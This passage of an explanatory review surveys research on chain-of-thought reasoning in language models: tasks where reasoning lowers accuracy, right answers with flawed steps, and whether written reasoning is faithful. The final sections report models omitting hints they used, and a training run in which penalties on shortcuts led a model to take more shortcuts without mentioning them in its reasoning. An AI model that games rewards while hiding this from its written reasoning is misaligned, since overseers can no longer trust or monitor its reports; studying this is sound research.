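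In the third task, models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. They guessed one vehicle at a time, received feedback, and went through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the group correctly for about 80% of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned the whole list in 2.9 passes on average. With a chain of thought, it needed 12.5 and typically got stuck at eight out of ten, the score it would get by using only the one feature.

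Results for the three models that did all six tasks show how far the parallel with people holds. Each cell gives the result for direct answers, then for chain of thought.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar (accuracy) | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Face recognition (accuracy) | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
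| Vehicles (passes needed, fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting contradictions, MNLI sentences (accuracy) | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Tilting cups (accuracy) | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing an apartment, closest options (accuracy) | 47% → 45% | 50% → 62% | 35% → 50% |

People get worse at spotting a contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true. With chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-4o got much better at this task, but Claude 3 Opus got slightly worse. People judge how two cups of water behave when tilted more accurately if they imagine tilting them than if they reason in words, but reasoning made no significant difference to the models' accuracy. People also choose worse apartments if they deliberate after seeing a long list of facts for a few seconds each, but the models mostly chose better ones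 when they reasoned.

Liu and colleagues had expected weaker effects on these last three tasks because models have seen a lot of formal logic in training, have no experience of handling cups, and can look back at every fact about an apartment. But the researchers also changed the tasks to suit the models, and acknowledge that these changes might explain the mismatch.

To check whether psychology had helped them find tasks where a chain of thought is unusually harmful, the researchers compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from those comparisons had as large an average drop in performance. Human performance therefore seems useful for finding tasks where a chain of thought does harm, but the test doesn't show that the cause is the same in models as in people.

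### Longer reasoning and irrelevant detail

With reasoning models, researchers can vary the amount of reasoning as well as turn it on and off. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason.

In the simplest test, the experimenters told models "you have an apple and an orange" and asked how many fruits there were. Between the description and the question, they inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or up to five snippets of Python code. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the probability statements, and with the code it became more accurate when it had a larger reasoning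 budget.

In another version, the question resembled a famous puzzle. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. When the experimenters set the reasoning budget, adding irrelevant statements tended to make answers more accurate, apparently because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

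Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Results varied between models. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students largely corrected the problem.

The experimenters varied the length of reasoning in two ways, which support different conclusions. They either requested a particular reasoning budget or sampled five responses to the same question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced the most striking result, a fall in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five numerical distractors. Accuracy did not fall like this when the experimenters requested a budget.

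It matters whether a model chose to write a long response or was given a larger budget, because a mistake or contradiction may itself cause a model to keep writing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. Gema and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles that require matching people to jobs, houses and so on from a list of clues. Longer responses were less accurate when models chose their own length, but requesting a larger budget had mixed effects.

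A follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), also sorted five responses to each question by length. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With misleading passages in the input, longer responses were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model. This makes distraction a more plausible cause of the lower accuracy, but the comparison still can't show whether the extra length causes errors or the model writes more when it is stuck.

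*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) gives evidence that less thinking can help models work out what people in a story believe or intend. Long deliberation went with wrong answers here too, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. Models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason first and compare their answer with the options afterwards countered that tendency.

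Longer reasoning doesn't lower accuracy on every task. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning on several standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant details. They designed most of their own tasks to expose particular weaknesses, so their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

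### Results on newer models

*SyntaxBench*, the benchmark of operations on characters, compares a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning on and off. The model had to say whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, after seeing zero, one or four solved examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

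With four examples, the model got 55 strings right only with thinking off and 2 right only with it on, as inferred from the reported odds ratio of 27.5 and net loss of 53 answers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss was on real palindromes, of which the model recognised 90.75% with thinking off and 77.25% with it on. It was almost never wrong about the other strings in either mode.

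Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples, so it doesn't always make the model worse at palindromes. The examples showed answers without reasoning, which may have led the model to think less carefully, but the experiment didn't test this. Switching modes also changes the template around the prompt and the length of the output. The comparison therefore measures the effect of switching modes, and the written reasoning may not account for the whole loss.

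*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking raised accuracy on some categories of common-sense questions and lowered it on others. Accuracy rose when the model had to look past the literal meaning of a remark to its social context. It fell on questions with a trick in the wording and on questions that invite a naive mistake about physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after further reasoning.

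Thinking sometimes has no effect on a model's weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how sources influence models' judgements, found that spurious numbers in a source swayed three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B about as much as a plausible method did, whether thinking was on or off.

Reasoning can also lead a model to skip the tools it has access to, or to use them badly. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model tried to do a calculation in its reasoning trace and got it wrong, but ran code and succeeded with thinking off. In other cases, the model decided that an online document was inaccessible before searching for it, or wrote a search query around an answer it already believed. These individual failures don't show that thinking makes such systems worse on average.

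### Could cut-off responses or scoring errors explain the losses?

Some reported drops in accuracy come from responses with no usable answer. In Liu and colleagues' apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the choices with the closest options fell from 42% to 6% when it reasoned first, well below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four apartments. The model often failed to return any answer after deliberating, so the score is a poor measure of how well it chose. Scores can also drop when reasoning models run out of tokens before answering.

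This explanation doesn't fit the clearest losses. In the vehicle task, GPT-4o stayed at exactly the score that the general rule achieves, and missing answers wouldn't produce that. In *SyntaxBench*, the scorers could read every answer Qwen3.6-27B gave on the palindromes, and random scoring errors would have affected other strings too. For the faces, Liu and colleagues worried that a chain of thought might make models lose track of the order of the images, so they tried a version that asked only whether two images showed the same person. Accuracy still fell.

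Some of the longest responses to the logic puzzles may have run out of tokens. Gema and colleagues estimate that even the largest puzzle takes about 6,400 tokens to solve, well within the limits of 16,000 for reasoning and 10,000 for the reply. But the estimate assumes that the model never has to backtrack, and the longest traces contained a lot of backtracking and second-guessing.

### Why steps can make an answer worse

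A common explanation is that errors accumulate. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also adds places to slip. Suppose a model divides a problem into n steps, all of which must be right, and each step fails with probability

0.01 + 0.64/n²

Suppose a model splits a problem into N steps, must get every step right, and has a 0.01 + 0.64/N² chance of error on each. The first term is the chance of a slip on any step, however easy, and the second is the chance of error due to the step's difficulty, which shrinks as the steps get smaller. The model would solve the problem 69% of the time with 2 steps, 85% with 8 and 66% with 40, so accuracy rises with the number of steps and then falls. If a more capable model could cut the 0.64 to 0.16, its best number of steps would drop from 8 to 4.

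*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this pattern by accumulating errors and find that the best length is shorter for more capable models. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes instead that errors arise from a limit on the model's capacity for attention, rather than from the difficulty of the individual steps. The simple calculation above also leaves out that reasoning models often go back and fix mistakes, so errors don't have to accumulate.

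Distraction is a better explanation than accumulating errors for why a model would miscount an apple and an orange, since counting them takes almost no steps. In the traces that Gema and colleagues examined, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. More reasoning gave them more opportunities to do this.

Words are probably a poor way to record what distinguishes the faces. All the candidates fitted the same description, so a model that compared descriptions would lose the differences it needed. Letters are easy to write down, so this can't fully explain the results for the artificial grammars, where the difficulty seems to be finding the pattern. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) studied tasks in which models infer a pattern from examples, and found that the models were bad at stating the pattern explicitly.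 Their final answers were better than the stated patterns would suggest, which implies that they also used patterns they hadn't put into words. Trying to state the pattern added noise and lowered accuracy overall.

The vehicle task shows that a model's choice of method can matter more than whether it writes out its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues gave the models strongly worded instructions to match licence plates, a chain of thought did as well as direct answers. Without those instructions, the models had used the steps to look for a general rule, and the text they wrote then led them away from the correct labels elsewhere in the prompt. A model can build on a bad approach in its own text in the same way that it builds on useful intermediate results.

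Reasoning may also lower accuracy by making answers more variable, especially on easy questions. If a model's direct answers are already right nearly every time, writing out steps can hardly improve them, but each new response is another chance to make a mistake. This fits Meincke and colleagues' results for questions answered correctly in every trial. *SyntaxBench* offers a similar explanation for the palindrome results, but the evidence there is weaker. The experimenters set the models to choose the most probable token each time, which removes most of the randomness between runs. Added variability would also probably have caused errors in both directions, but Qwen3.6-27B became more likely to reject real palindromes, which looks more like a systematic bias.

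## How often are the written steps wrong when the answer is right?

Published estimates of how often right answers come with wrong steps range from about 1% to 100%. The rate depends on how hard the problems are for the model, how easy the answers are to guess, and what the checkers count as an error.

### How wrong steps lead to a right answer

Wei and colleagues give an example from LaMDA, an early Google model. The problem was to find how many of 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave to eat. The model worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting either group from 36. Its answer was right only because the three groups happen to be the same size. If a quarter of the penguins had gone into the cave, the same steps would have given 9 instead of 15.

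A program that scores only the final answer gives this solution full marks, and training can reward it in the same way. Developers often have a model write many solutions, compare each final answer with a key, and adjust the model to make the solutions with right answers more likely. The adjustment applies to the whole text, so it also reinforces any false steps. Training makes a faulty method less likely if it gives wrong answers to other training questions, but the model may keep using one that usually works. Rewarding each step separately would help, but a person or another model would have to judge the steps.

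The easier an answer is to guess, the more often this happens. Suppose a model's steps are valid with probability s and then always lead to the right answer, while invalid steps lead to it with probability g. The share of right answers that come with invalid steps is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

| Chance that invalid steps reach the right answer | Steps valid in 90% of attempts | In 50% | In 20% |
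|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (yes/no question) | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| 1/4 (four options) | 3% | 20% | 50% |
| 1/100 (a number that is hard to guess) | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

### What counts as a wrong step

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's right answers to GSM8K word problems, which require a number and offer no options. In their appendix, they list the penguin answer as the only one LaMDA reached by chance, though their main text gives the number as two. They count seven imperfect solutions in total, including the penguin answer. One case in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. LaMDA solved only 14% of GSM8K, so its right answers probably came mostly from the easier problems. Wei and colleagues warned that wrong reasoning was much more likely to produce right answers on multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

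Whether another of the seven solutions contains errors depends on how an error is defined. The problem describes two houses, each with three two-window bedrooms and four other windows. The model wrote that there were 8 and then 12 windows "in each house", although these were totals for both houses, and added them to get 20. Wei and colleagues classed the solution as correct but underspecified, but both statements are false if read literally.

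Later studies use different definitions of a flawed solution. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a solution is flawed if it skips an essential step or shows a misunderstanding of a concept, but checkers may ignore slips that don't affect the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues count any false claim as a flaw, even a harmless one, but not a missing justification. Checkers would probably pass the window solution under the 2025 rule and fail it under the 2026 one, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

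### Proofs in mathematics competitions

Competition problems often have answers that are much easier to find than to prove. Take the problem of finding every prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. Trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 gives 6, 11, 27, 51 and 123, of which only 11 is prime. These trials suggest the correct answer, p = 3, but don't rule out larger primes. The proof is that any prime other than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so p² leaves a remainder of 1 and p² + 2 is a multiple of 3. A model that stops after the trials gets the answer right without a valid argument.

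In early 2025, wrong steps were very common in models' correctly answered hard problems. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) examined models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the reasoning was fully correct for 12.5% of o1's right answers, 14.3% of o3-mini's, and none of those from o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0. The first two figures are one in eight and about one in seven, which suggests that the models gave few right answers.

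*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a higher share of sound reasoning. Models got 117 of 146 olympiad-type problems right, and human checkers found the reasoning sound in 49.6% of those cases. The problems came from three sources. On two of them, models answered about 90% correctly, and more than half of the right answers had sound reasoning. On the third, models got only 13 of 31 right, none with sound reasoning. This fits the formula above, in which right answers are least trustworthy on the problems the model most often gets wrong. The paper attributes the unsound reasoning to training on final answers, which is plausible, but these counts alone can't show the cause.

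The largest of these studies is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their national selection, marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. One part of the study used problems from 2025 competitions that ask only for a final answer, and judges checked the reasoning in the solutions that got the answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on the final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. So roughly three in ten of o3's right answers lacked a valid proof, compared with fewer than one in ten of Gemini's. A model's accuracy on final answers is therefore a poor guide to how sound its reasoning is.

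Incorrect proofs rarely include a warning. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 of them. Only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

Models have since become much better at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the highest score of any model. A few months later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). RedNote submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Full marks at the IMO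 require a complete argument for every problem, so a right answer with a gap in its proof would have lost points.

Research mathematics is harder. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, Nature, 2026) describes First Proof, a test in which mathematicians formally graded solutions to ten research-level problems that were not in the models' training data. The best model got six or seven right in June 2026. In *IMProofBench* (2025), another set of research-level problems, GPT-5.4 wrote a complete solution in 49% of cases and scored 75% on the final-answer questions. Only 45 of the problems had both a proof part and a final-answer part, so the gap between these figures isn't the rate of flawed right answers. The correlation between the final-answer scores and the human graders' scores was 0.51, so final answers are a useful but rough guide to the quality of a proof.

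### Who grades the proofs

Most of these studies relied on people. *MathArena* (2025) describes the usual procedure for proofs: experts write a marking scheme like the competition's own, with points for partial progress, and apply it to anonymised solutions. Even experts disagree. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges marked the same proof, they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then

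(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

Models are getting better at grading proofs. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, they did little or no better than chance at telling correct proofs from clearly wrong ones. A few months later, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, almost as often as two people agreed with each other. But a yes/no verdict is easier than a detailed mark. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably flagged incorrect proofs but misjudged how much partial credit they deserved. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* reports that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

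Automatic grading still can't fully replace experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as graders and found that even the best had considerable room for improvement. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that frontier models were too expensive to grade a large benchmark, and that the cheaper ones were either too inaccurate or favoured certain models.

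### Finding the first wrong step

Another way to measure step validity is to mark only the first wrong step, because later steps may follow correctly from that mistake and it is unclear whether to count them as errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used this method on sets of 300 solutions. Each set included 45 solutions with right answers, because those can contain errors too.

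Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models debated all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

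Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did no damage:

- Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't change the requested result.
- Two broke the argument for the answer.

Only about 1% of the right answers, two in total, depended on luck. In one, the task was to count how many values lie below 14. The model's steps wrongly treated two of the values as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. In the other, the question was whether a mute raises or lowers one of a violin's resonance frequencies. The model's reasoning was about the amplitude instead, and the answer was right because a mute lowers both.

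The figure of 24 is uncertain. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases, and when both named a step, they chose the same one only about half the time. The lead author set the label for 16 of the 24. The human and model labellers could also see the right answer, which might have made them miss subtle errors in solutions that reached it.

An error in the steps is strong evidence that the answer is wrong, but not proof, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. Overall, 65% of the solutions had a right answer, but only 22% of those with an error did (24 of 107). A reader who finds a mistake can correct it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer no longer follows, the steps give no reason to believe it, and it may be right only by chance. Even if the answer is right, the faulty method is likely to fail on the next question,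 as it would with a different number of penguins in the cave.

### Whether models notice the errors

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight models would find more errors in the physics solutions if they were also given the right answers. With the answers, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer, but no more of the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right one.

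The researchers then gave seven of the models false information. When they presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as correct, the share of these solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error without a reference answer, but in 98 of these it passed the solution when given the false one. When the researchers paired a sound solution with a wrong reference answer, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a step before the conclusion, although the labels showed no error there. With an answer key, the models largely checked the conclusion and judged the steps to match. Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues rejected or corrected the reference answers to 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

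Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested whether knowing the right answer helps models with the reasoning steps. Four models first looked for errors in existing solutions. Having the answer changed their overall accuracy at identifying the first error by only about one point. The models then wrote their own reasoning for 500 problems from four datasets. Having the answer consistently improved the reasoning's scores, which were assigned automatically, on only one dataset.

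Ling and colleagues conclude that flawed steps come from the structure of the reasoning, not from uncertainty about the answer. Their evidence is weak because the automatic scores measured how closely the text kept to its source and how informative and grammatical it was, none of which directly shows whether a step follows from the one before.

Models have particular trouble with their own mistakes. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of other models' proofs. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong rationale, then asked each model whether its answer was right but its reasoning wrong. On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time. GPT-5 did so only 47% of the time, which is about chance. A "no" could mean either that the model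 missed the flaw or that it hadn't written a flawed rationale. A model that tends to answer yes would also score well.

When the rationale was meant to be incomplete rather than wrong, agreement fell to 46%. But incompleteness is hard to define. The example in the prompt asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and answers 11 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig treat this as insufficient, but a model could reasonably call it complete, because it rules out the other three options and 11 is small enough that checking 2 and 3 proves it is prime.

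Mancoridis and Hitzig's medical data concern mistakes in whole responses, not individual steps. Models that agreed with themselves more often across all the tests also repeated more of the mistakes physicians had confirmed in a set of clinical cases, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. A model's approval of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is safe to follow. In triage, models commonly gave broadly correct recommendations but left out safety warnings, follow-up steps or the signs that call for urgent care. Checking only the main recommendation would miss these omissions.

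## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Written reasoning often shows only part of what produced the answer, or none of it. Models regularly leave out something that changed their answer, and on easy questions they can write reasons for an answer they would have given anyway. Readers can learn more from the reasoning when the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing out steps.

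Nobody can judge whether the reasoning is faithful just by reading it, because steps that are true and relevant may still have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers therefore change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, or change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

In the first kind of test, the tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The tester then asks the same question with a hint that points to D, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks D is right. If the model now answers D, the hint probably changed its answer. The tester then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning supports D only with facts from the question, it leaves out what probably changed the answer.

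Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested a subtler influence in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put solved examples in the prompt and reordered the options in those examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. As nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

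Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use to reach an answer. Some hints were innocent, and others suggested that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Such rates need a correction for chance, because a model may change its answer at random. Suppose that, on 100 questions with four options, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to the other two options. Random switches should be spread evenly across the options, so they would account for about 5 of the 30. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 5 cases, the corrected rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%, rather than 5 out of 30.

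Hidden influences can be rare even when a model seldom mentions the hints that change its answers. If a hint changes 4% of a model's answers and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases, the hint has changed 3% of the answers without being mentioned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and found that, without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time.

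*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. Models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" They sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The models were probably biased towards yes or no on that kind of question, but their arguments didn't mention this. A later version of the paper reports rates of unfaithful reasoning of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on.

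Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The hint test measures how often the model's reasoning mentions an influence known to have changed its answer, while the paired questions measure how often one particular influence, which nobody planted, is strong enough to make two answers contradict each other. The second figure is closer to what a user would encounter, but it misses any influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

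### Changing the reasoning

In the second kind of test, the tester lets the model write its reasoning, edits the text and has the model continue from the edited version. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made several kinds of edit:

- They cut the reasoning short. If the model still gives the same answer, it probably didn't need the missing steps.
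- They inserted a mistake. If the answer doesn't follow the mistake, the model may not be relying on that step.
- They paraphrased the text. If the answer changes although the meaning hasn't, something in the wording mattered that a reader would overlook.

They found cases in which larger models ignored their own reasoning when they gave the final answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show why the choice of edit matters. They gave five small models four sets of questions with two options each. For each model and task, they took 50 right answers and replaced the reasoning either with three dots or with a slightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

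| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% → 87.8% | 2% | 70% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% → 89.0% | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% → 89.6% | 20% | 38% |

On anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, removing the model's reasoning made little difference to its answers, yet the model usually followed misleading reasoning. So reasoning may influence an answer even when the model can answer without it. A tester could conclude that the reasoning didn't matter or that it mattered a great deal, depending on whether they only removed it or only corrupted it.

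The sports result suggests that the edit itself can also disturb the model. Gemma answered 77.8% of these questions correctly without reasoning and 89.0% with it. Of the questions it got right with reasoning, it must therefore have got at least three quarters right without it too. Removing the reasoning should then have changed at most about 25% of those answers, but replacing it with three dots changed 52%. The model had just seen four worked examples with full reasoning, and seeing dots in place of a fifth may have confused it.

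When a reasoning model gives the same answer after its reasoning is edited, the result is even harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. At one of five points in each trace, they inserted wrong steps, made-up mathematical facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly all the problems.

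The models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" and went back over the work, and some kinds of interference made the traces more than 200% longer. They seem to have recovered by doing more reasoning in writing. This is evidence that they were using the text, even though a simple reading of the test would suggest that the traces had little influence on their answers.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, making the traces shorter and the answers less accurate, even though it was meant to preserve the content. The paraphrases had fewer expressions of doubt, which seem to prompt a model to check its work. Someone summarising the argument would probably leave those expressions out.

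Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, combine the effect of an edit with a test of consistency. They start the model's thinking with a flawed argument for a conclusion that differs from the one it reached on its own. The model passes if it meets two conditions:

- In both the original and the altered response, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model identifies what was wrong with the earlier part.
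- The planted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

Twelve open reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on consistency, and did worst in mathematics and code. In a typical failure, the reasoning supports one conclusion and the answer gives another, with no explanation for the switch. A reader has reason to distrust such a response, whatever the cause.

The models had to continue from an argument they hadn't written, so the 49.7% doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers come with unrelated reasoning. A model also fails the second condition if it keeps to its own conclusion throughout, even if that conclusion is right. Von Recum and colleagues would count the same behaviour as robustness.

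### Answers settled before the reasoning

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it has written any reasoning. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then took the difference between the two averages. They scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction of that difference.

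The prediction's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where most of the models gained a lot from writing out steps.

An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. For example, we can predict that someone working out 2 + 2 on paper will get 4 before they have done the sum. So while the model was writing, Cox and colleagues also pushed its activations along the direction they had found. This changed right answers to wrong ones more often than an equally strong push in a random direction did.

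The written reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to defend a wrong answer about sport. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct and the answer contradicted it. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that it was the newest of the three. These examples show that a model can write reasons for an answer that those reasons didn't produce. They don't show how often this happens without interference. The interference also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may partly have acted on the answer directly.

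The evidence was weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and pushing its activations had barely more effect than a random push. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models reach more of their answers within the trace.

Whether the written reasoning shows what produced the answer may depend on the kind of decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied whether reasoning models refuse or comply with harmful and harmless requests. In four models, including GPT-OSS 20B, the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself predicted it poorly, so someone reading the text wouldn't have been able to foresee the decision at that point.

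Ri and colleagues then cut the traces at various points and sampled eight final responses from each. On a scale from 0 (all responses agree) to 1 (an even split), disagreement averaged less than 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. Many traces seemed to weigh both sides, with one sentence leaning towards refusal and a later one towards compliance. But about 74% of these shifts came when at least 95% of the sampled responses already went the same way.

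Thinking left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. As Ri and colleagues point out, an early decision is not a fault in itself, since many requests are clearly acceptable or clearly not. A model can also plausibly decide in a single pass whether to refuse, but not complete a long calculation, so these results are only weak evidence about reasoning traces in mathematics.

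### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Developers reward models for good results, but a model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the task requires. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

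Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%.

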